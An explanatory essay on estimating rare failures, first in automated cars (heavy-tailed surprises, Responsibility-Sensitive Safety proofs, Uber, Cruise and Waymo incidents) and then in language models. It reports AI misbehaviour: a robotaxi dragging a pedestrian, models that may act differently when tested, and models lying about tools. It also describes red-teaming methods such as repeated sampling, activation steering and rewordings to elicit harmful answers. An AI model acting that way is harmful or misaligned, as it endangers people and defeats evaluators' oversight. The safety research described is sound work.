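Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, used two imaginary cars to illustrate the problem at a NASA workshop. Each car encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, so each encounters about a thousand in a billion miles of testing.

| | Car with few kinds of surprise | Car with many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
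| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | practically all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | very long, if every repair works | 1.01 million miles |

The engineers for the second car might repair a thousand faults and make it only 1% safer. If they continued this way, they would need about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that there are so many different rare events that their combined effect matters, even though each one adds very little.

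The engineers could find out which car they have by applying the Good-Turing estimate to the surprises. In the first car, almost no surprise would be the only one of its kind, so the estimated chance that the next is of a new kind is close to zero. In the second car, about 990 of the thousand surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. A developer that keeps a careful log can therefore check how heavy the tail is without waiting to see how much the repairs help. Outsiders mostly can't, because companies don't publish such logs.

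Koopman invented the numbers, and the slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". In the example, each kind of surprise also needs its own fix, though one better detector might handle thousands of kinds at once. A 2018 post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, accepts that engineers can infer whole classes of unusual situations from recorded ones, but warns that simply driving, failing and fixing may never be enough.

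In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that many rare situations are unusual combinations of ordinary things. If someone rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A car may have encountered thousands of people, poles and stop signs and still get this wrong. Koopman doubts that collecting more data will solve this in the foreseeable future.

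Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so surprises that lead to serious injury have been rare so far. This doesn't refute the heavy-tail argument, which is about how much further repairs can lower the rate, because a low rate can still be hard to reduce. Waymo's record does count against Koopman's stronger statement that news about robotaxis makes it obvious that the remaining risk is still too high. News reports show that failures happen, but not how often compared with human drivers.

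Robotaxi companies already use people to help with some situations that testing didn't cover. When a car's software has low confidence, it can request help from a remote assistant, who may never have seen the situation either but can often make sense of it. The developer then doesn't need to list every situation, but the car must detect when it can't handle one. Koopman points out that this is hard to guarantee because learned systems tend to be overconfident in exactly these cases. The assistant also needs enough time and a good enough view, and will sometimes be wrong.

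### Probability of failure per scenario

Estimates of new situations don't include how the car behaves in familiar ones. The probability θ that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use covers both, and Zhao and colleagues also write it without dividing the scenarios into types:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the operational profile. The integral adds up the probability of every scenario in which the car fails.

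The car that breaks its 2 m requirement whenever another car cuts in less than 11 m ahead would have a different θ in different traffic, even though the car itself hadn't changed. If gaps in real traffic were spread evenly between 5 and 50 m, its θ for cut-ins would be 6/45, or 13%. If only one real cut-in in 10,000 were less than 11 m ahead, its θ would be 0.01%.

Both parts of the integral are uncertain for scenarios that nobody has recorded. De Gelder and colleagues used two methods, and their crash estimates differed by a factor of 40. Both estimates fell as the researchers used more of their recordings. With few recordings, the fitted curves assigned more probability to extreme cut-ins, where the crashes occur.

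Neither random driving nor testing by scenario type always lowers θ more. The table compares them in an invented example with 10,000 tests, either drawn at random from real traffic or divided equally among 1,000 types. The car has two faults. When a child steps out from behind a van, which happens in one scenario in a million, the car hits the child half the time. It also comes too close to the car ahead in 1% of starts at traffic lights, which make up 5% of scenarios. Engineers repair any fault that a test reveals.

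| Expected failures per million scenarios | Before testing | After random tests | After equal tests of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child behind a van | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Start at traffic lights | 500 | 3.4 | 452 |
| Total | 500.5 | 3.9 | 452 |

Ten tests with a child are almost certain to reveal the first fault, but ten starts at traffic lights will probably miss the second. Random driving tends to find the second fault and miss the first, and it removes over 99% of the failures. But if hitting a child is 10,000 times as bad as coming too close at the lights, ten tests of each situation remove about 92% of the expected harm, while random driving removes only about 9%.

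The same model also gives the risk that a fault is expected to leave after testing. If a fault causes a failure with probability q in each scenario, and engineers repair it if a test reveals it, the expected failure probability after t random tests is q(1 − q)ᵗ. This is largest when q is about 1/t. After 10,000 tests, engineers will have found most of the faults that are more common than this, and much rarer ones add little risk individually. Faults with a probability near 1 in 10,000 leave the most risk, about 37 failures per million scenarios each, on average. One such fault may be tolerable, but a car that had a thousand of them before testing would still fail in nearly 4% of scenarios on average.

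Zhao and colleagues leave open whether to count failures per trip instead of per scenario, and nobody has yet derived an acceptable value of θ from accident statistics for human drivers. For very rare failures, they suggest combining test results with earlier evidence through conservative Bayesian inference, but acknowledge that suitable evidence about automated vehicles is hard to find.

### A provably safe following distance

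Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and automated driving systems, has long argued against relying on data alone. Its *why learning from data gets harder in the tail* argues that learning to drive from examples is difficult because hard cases are rare and many situations have more than one right response. In 2017, Mobileye researchers proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that a car can follow in situations that never appeared in any data.

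Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, reject absolute safety as a goal because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, can't prevent them from driving into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a collision and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), by different researchers, also states that avoiding every situation in which others could hit the car is neither possible nor meaningful.

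RSS expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, should be careful where the view is limited, and should avoid a crash whenever possible without causing another. The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the hardest braking RSS allows for. The car behind takes up to 0.5 seconds to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at 2 m/s² for that whole time, reaching 21 m/s. It then brakes at a fairly comfortable 4 m/s². The gap it needs at the start is the distance it travels before stopping minus the distance the leader travels.

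| Part of the calculation | Formula | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind, before it brakes | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Car behind, while braking | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Leader, while braking | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25 m |
| Safe distance | 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 | 40.4 m |

In general, with own speed v, leader's speed u, response time ρ, acceleration a, own braking b and leader's braking B, the safe distance is

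d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the car behind brakes more gently than the leader. Once it is the faster of the two, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest at the end. At 20 m/s, 40.4 m is a gap of two seconds, about what driving instructors recommend.

The proof for a whole journey goes step by step. While the gap is larger than d, the cars can't be touching. When the gap shrinks to d, the car must respond, and the calculation guarantees that it will stop in time whatever the leader does. Once the gap is safe again, the car can drive normally until the gap next shrinks to d. If the car stops first, it stays stopped until the gap is safe.

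The car in front may brake gently, tap the brakes six times, speed up and then stop dead. The result holds for every such manoeuvre within the assumed limits, including ones nobody has tested or imagined. No number of track tests could establish that. When several cars are nearby, the automated car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest.

The proof also remains valid after a software update. Mileage from the old release counts for less, but the formula is the same, and engineers only have to check that the updated car still follows it.

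### When the leader brakes harder

If the leader brakes at more than 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. Suppose a sports car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 20 m instead of 25 m. The car behind, starting 40.4 m back and braking at 4 m/s², needs another 5 m to stop, so it hits the sports car at about 23 km/h. If the leader instead runs into a fallen concrete beam and stops at once, the car behind hits it at about 51 km/h.

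Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares an instant stop by the car ahead, which the rules exclude on purpose, to that car being struck by a comet. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that some limit is unavoidable. If the automated vehicle allowed for instant stops, it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In this example, the gap would grow from 40 to 65 m, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, so that everyone knows what a driver may assume about others.

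The formula assumes gentle braking, which also provides a margin. If the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 after its half-second delay, it stops within 37.8 m and avoids hitting the car ahead, even if that car stopped instantly. The proof doesn't guarantee this, but a sensible design would use it.

Other drivers break the rules in more ordinary ways. A car that cuts in 15 m ahead immediately creates an unsafe gap, so the guarantee doesn't apply, because it assumes a safe gap at the start. Under RSS the automated car must still respond, and the driver who cut in is to blame if they collide. *Vision Zero* (2019), another paper from Mobileye, claims that crashes caused by driving decisions would become rare if everyone followed RSS completely. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers will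 always do so, but accepts that the rules help establish who was responsible for a crash.

A car could follow RSS perfectly, and so be blameless, yet still have many crashes if other people often misjudged its driving. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would include these crashes because it covers crashes regardless of fault, but a proof that the car never causes a collision would not account for them.

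### Ice and the wrong braking distance

The formula also depends on the car being able to brake at 4 m/s². On ice it may manage only 2 m/s². If the car in front has just reached a dry stretch and brakes at 8 m/s² while the car behind is still on the ice, the car behind hits it at about 53 km/h.

If the whole road is icy and neither car can brake at more than 2 m/s², the car in front also takes a long way to stop, and a gap of 20.5 m is enough. Patchy ice is therefore a bigger problem for the proof than ice everywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet, icy or snowy roads, but the car has to select the right values before it needs to brake, which is difficult with thin ice.

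### What the sensors report

RSS calculates the safe distance from measured positions and speeds. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 18 m/s but the sensors measure 20 m/s, RSS gives a safe distance of 40.4 m when the car needs 45.1 m. If the detector misses the vehicle ahead, RSS calculates no safe distance to it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem from driving decisions, with its own evidence. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, and they calculate that checking this on the road would take about 30 billion miles. They consider recordings enough for checking detectors but not driving decisions, because those affect what other people do. They also propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object. If each fails once in about 30,000 hours, both fail together about once in a billion hours. They estimate that on the order of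 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough.

However, the failures have to be independent. A shared weakness that makes both systems fail together once in 10 million hours would exceed the target rate a hundredfold, yet 100,000 hours of recordings would almost certainly not reveal it. Hasuo lists uncertain perception among the open problems of RSS and describes attempts to make the rules tolerate measurement errors or to use a neural network's confidence scores. The second approach would fail if the network gave a wrong output a high score.

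### From one rule to a whole drive

Hasuo explains that engineers prove RSS rules one driving scenario at a time. A rule for following another vehicle in a single lane does not apply at a crossing, and each new rule needs its own mathematical conditions and proof. A complete guarantee would therefore need a complete list of scenarios, the same goal as in the coupon collector problem. It would also need a proof that the driving software obeys the rules, but the software contains learned components too complex for such a proof.

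Engineers usually get around both problems by putting a simple, checkable controller beside the complex one. The complex controller drives as long as an RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a decision module switches to the simple controller, which carries out the response that the proof requires, such as braking at 4 m/s². The complex controller takes over again once the condition holds with a margin. Engineers then need to verify only the simple controller and the switch, however unusual the rest of the software is. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on this design.

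In a scenario without a rule, the car relies on the complex controller alone. Hasuo considers even an incomplete set of rules worthwhile, because it protects the car in the scenarios it covers, and because a proven rule stays proven and others can reuse it for decades. This is a fair defence of RSS as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that a car with RSS is proven safe, and Hasuo doesn't claim that it is.

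A developer can also measure how often the assumptions fail. If a car that obeys the following rule hits its leader, at least one assumption must have been false, so the rate of such crashes can't exceed the combined rate of false assumptions. Suppose leaders brake at more than 8 m/s² once in 10 million km, the road is too slippery once in 5 million, and the sensors misjudge the gap once in 2 million (invented figures). The crash rate is then at most one in 1.25 million km. The true rate would be much lower, since most of these events happen when nobody needs to brake hard. A modest fleet can record enough of these events to count them, but deaths are too rare to count this way.

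This works only for assumptions that someone has written down, because nobody counts how often a case happens until an engineer has thought of it. The formula above assumes that no car drives backwards, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a separate definition for a car in front that suddenly reverses into a parking space.

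## Which situations got past the testing?

In most of the well-documented failures of automated cars on public roads, the developer had foreseen the situation. The software already had a response to stopped school buses, flood water and closed lanes, but the response was wrong. These failures show how well a developer handled known situations, but they are weak evidence about unknown ones.

Almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards, so it is fairer to judge foreseeability by what the developer had already built into the software or had good reason to expect.

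### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 m away. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

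The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second pause before emergency braking to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the test driver during the pause. The driver was looking at a phone, and the NTSB gave this inattention as the probable cause. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the pause, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph.

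This behaviour was unlisted only because Uber had left out something that drivers see every day. Uber later removed the pause and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The second repair is more general because it should also help with a person pushing a pram or a wheelie bin.

Waymo recalled software that could drive its vehicles into chains and gates across the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and software older than the release of 7 November 2024, which Waymo introduced six months before it filed the recall. Many car parks have a chain or a gate, so a developer could have listed these obstacles too.

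### Familiar things in an unfamiliar combination

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup was pointing one way and travelling another. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated its fleet within about a month. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a situation that no reasonable engineer would have written down as a test scenario.

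Another combination led to a recall in November 2026. A Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

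Any sensible list of test conditions would include an officer directing traffic and an obstructed view. Suppose a scenario language has 200 terms (an invented figure). These form 19,900 pairs, and a developer could simulate all of them, including an officer directing traffic where the view is obstructed. But describing the towed pickup takes at least four terms, for the tow truck, the pickup, its backward direction and its angle. There are about 65 million sets of four terms, and each set has many concrete versions.

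### What the car did after the collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After a light side impact, pulling out of traffic is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it was dangerous. A scenario test that ends at impact doesn't cover this decision, and Waymo's collision avoidance tests also leave out later collisions.

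Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and changed it so that a car stays where it is after such a crash. In the recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of meeting such a crash was about 5% to 40%. Cruise was therefore unlikely to find the fault in time by driving, and would probably have had to find it by thinking about what can follow a collision.

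The fix was never properly tested on the road. Cruise lost its California permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Stopping for a school bus and then driving on

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo designed its cars to do so, but in autumn 2025 some of them stopped or slowed and then drove past while the arm was still out. Waymo gave the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

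The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo, this feature did not cause the problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

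So the situation was on the list, and a software update caused the failure. Running the old and new releases through the same scenarios should have revealed it, provided the simulated bus stood still for long enough.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed the repaired software on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time. At that rate, they drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, about one for every 1.5 million miles, but it linked no collisions to it.

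### Did the school-bus fix work?

The violations continued. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, cited 19 documented cases in Austin, Texas, in an email. Education Week (2026) reported that the city's school district had documented 23 cases as of 23 January 2026.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases, which happened on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

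This failure was different from the one that Waymo had repaired. The November update stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but it could not stop a person from giving the wrong answer. A repair can completely remove one cause of a behaviour without ending the behaviour, because other causes remain. A broader rule, such as requiring a second opinion before a car passes anything that its software classifies as a school bus, would cover more of them, though cars would then block the road for longer behind broken-down buses.

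In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). This may partly reflect greater exposure, because Waymo's cars drove much further after the update than in the two months before it.

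Suppose NHTSA's count began when the faulty release spread through the fleet and ran to the end of March 2026. In that period, the cars drove 18 million miles before the update and roughly 80 million after it. If 60% of the incidents came after the update, the incident rate per mile fell by about two thirds. If 90% did, the rate doubled. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that the total is hidden, so outsiders can't tell which percentage is closer.

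Waymo also says it has had no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and violations lead to citations only if someone records them. Whatever the violation rate is now, the first repair did not make the cars wait in every situation until the stop arm was retracted.

### Repairing one motorway closure at a time

Waymo's cars drove into lanes closed for roadworks in three separate periods of 2026, although roadworks are among the most foreseeable situations on a motorway. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the events of April and May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the autumn figures from the next recall.

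| Dates in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix: cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks | Restricted motorway driving until it had improved how cars notice and respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Restricted motorway driving again and updated the software |
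| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven events in closed lanes | Stopped motorway driving nationwide; no final repair by the end of November |

The causes varied. In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise the signs. In the Bay Area the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. A car that moves away from a hazard and into a row of cones is applying a good rule in a situation where it doesn't fit, much like the car that got out of the school bus's way.

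Waymo's cars began receiving the May repair on 16 June, and Waymo returned to motorways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of NHTSA's recall data. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways. The department noted that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. In one of the latest incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing all the traffic behind them, and it briefly drove on the shoulder.

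Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Three groups of failures in seven months, two of them after corrective measures, are hard to describe that way. The cars may have handled thousands of other closures correctly, and each repair may have lowered the failure rate, but Waymo would need to publish how many closures its cars have met to show this. Its low crash rate does not answer the regulator's concern, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events and its published comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways.

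### Flood water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. The developers had foreseen floods and built a way to detect them, but the car's response was too weak.

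Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may drive. It changed their maps and used weather-related controls to keep them away from faster roads likely to flood. These restrictions can work within hours and need no new software, but they depend on predicting where the water will be.

About two weeks after filing the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company also paused service there in November, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic. The April restriction was for faster roads, so it may not have applied to those streets. Waymo's Californian operating domain allows "all rain", but rainfall is a poor guide to how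 deep the water on the road is.

### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company later wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

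Suppose a thousand cars each send one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Eight or nine staff are busy at any time. If each car instead sends a question every five minutes, the work needs a hundred staff. With only 30 on duty, the queue grows by about 140 questions a minute. (These figures are invented.)

A test with one car and one dark signal would not reveal this, because remote staff would answer promptly and the car would drive on. The developer had foreseen the event, and the car's response mostly worked, but the testing missed the number of cars asking for help at once. Waymo said it would give its software information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. That addresses power cuts, but a mobile network failure could also cut many cars off from remote staff at the same time.

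The motorway incursions also came in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same row of cones, so seven incursions at similar closures on one day provide much less information than seven unrelated failures would.

Under California rules approved in April 2026, emergency officials can direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and companies must answer their calls within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can use this power whatever the cause of the problem, even in a situation that no engineer has listed. But someone must still notice the problem, and cars that are already stuck may be unable to leave.

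### How a failure becomes public

These cases are not a random sample of what goes wrong. Some became public because somebody was hurt, as in Tempe and Santa Monica. The car that tried to overtake the highway patrol became widely known through a video. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, so a city without such cameras could have as many violations and report none.

When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, it had one reported incident, but it inferred from the distance Waymo's cars were driving that earlier incidents were likely. Waymo's filing supports this inference, since the first case the company later traced to the fault had not led to a citation.

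The same selection makes known situations look like a larger share of the problem than they are. School bus violations, for example, are a named offence in law, and cameras are used to detect them. If a car hesitates dangerously because of a situation that has no name, and nobody is hurt, the event may be recorded only in the company's logs. The public cases therefore can't show what fraction of all failures comes from situations that nobody had listed.

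They also leave out the new situations that cars handled without trouble. To estimate how often a car fails in new situations, an outsider would need to know how many it has met in total. The 7,000 dark junctions are a rare published example of such a total, but Waymo did not say at how many of them a car got stuck.

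## Can rare failures of a general-purpose AI model be estimated before release?

RAND's formula for test miles also applies to general-purpose AI, meaning models and agents that accept open-ended tasks. Suppose a developer sends a language model 30 million independent test requests and sees no failures. Three divided by 30 million is one in ten million, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that. If people then send the model a billion requests a day, the claim still allows 100 failures a day. Claiming less than one a day would take 3 billion tests without a failure. (These figures are an illustration.)

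Tests of this size are far more practical for a language model than for a car. They need computers but no roads or drivers, every copy of a released model is identical, and companies can replay logged requests to the next model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates failure rates on school maths problems with an evaluation size of one million. On one type of problem, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time. Where a model made no mistakes, the paper gives an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million.

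The calculation's assumptions hold better for maths problems, which have right answers and are separate from one another, than for much of what people ask of a general-purpose model.

| Assumption | Automated cars | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays the same | Developers update the software long before a fleet has driven far enough | A developer can freeze a release and test it millions of times |
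| Tests resemble real use | Test drivers can choose typical routes | Logged requests are typical, but users adapt and some attack |
| Trials are independent | Roughly true of separate trips | Roughly true of separate questions, but not of steps in a long task |
| Testers can recognise a failure | Crashes leave damage and reports | A person or another model has to judge each answer |
| There is a human benchmark | Deaths, injuries and crashes per mile | None that people agree on |
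| The system behaves the same in a test | Engineers mostly take this for granted | A model may recognise the test and act differently |

### Estimating what the test didn't contain

Several groups have tried to improve on counting failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) to tiny models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They ran over 4 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect plain sampling to find the token even once.

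Importance sampling, which testers also use for cars, gave the best estimates. The other approach fits a curve to the model's internal values and extends it to rare outputs. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling, and it doesn't require finding an input that produces the failure. One version splits each internal state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples become about 4 billion artificial ones.

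That trick assumes the two parts vary independently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it tends to overestimate rare outputs because the parts are often related. Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. The experiments also used small models and single tokens, which is very different from judging whether a commercial model will give dangerous advice.

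### Extrapolating from the worst requests

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Each request therefore has its own probability of producing harm, which testers can estimate even if a single answer to each request would have revealed no harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in a test set to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

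Let Q(n) be the probability of harm that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where the tester fits c and k to the ten worst requests. Suppose the worst request in 100 produces harm once in a million answers, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (invented figures). With ten times as many requests, the probability has gone from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten, the worst request in 10,000 will produce harm about twice in 1,000 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

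Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their settings, about a third of the forecasts were too low.

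A factor of ten is a wide margin, but plain counting would often have given an estimate of zero. The larger weakness is that the same model wrote both the test requests and the "deployment" requests. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extrapolate to more requests of the same kind, but not that it can extrapolate to users who change their approach after a refusal. Most of the forecasts were also for the probability of one particular harmful sentence, since checking every possible harmful answer takes repeated sampling. Like estimates based on near misses on the road, the curve doesn't account for a failure that has no milder versions in the test set.

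*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make extrapolations of a model's worst risk scores more accurate by training the model to fit them. The method applies a correction only when it would also lower the risk score for that task.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had been trained by their developers to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

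To avoid drawing so many answers, the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make it more willing to help with harmful requests, then weighted the results to correct for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 of them. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models. The experiments also covered only single questions and models that don't reason before they answer.

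Rewording a request can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance was about five in a trillion, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is very uncertain because 10,000 answers are too few to confirm a probability that small, but the estimates for other requests also shifted by several orders of magnitude. A tester who tries one wording therefore learns little about the others.

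Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the 70% were versions of questions that also appeared in the 30%. Predicting how a model responds to new questions would be harder.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures using only a model's answers. Their method divides a rare failure into levels of increasing severity. If a tenth of prompts pass the first level, a tenth of those pass the next, and so on, the probability of passing four levels is one in 10,000. They could estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries, and they applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generate the prompts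 from another model's vocabulary, not from what people type, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to reproduce the operational profile is to use recorded conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next answer, and another model checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real answers and compare the rates of misbehaviour.

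They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They improved the method after the model's release, but finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
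| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

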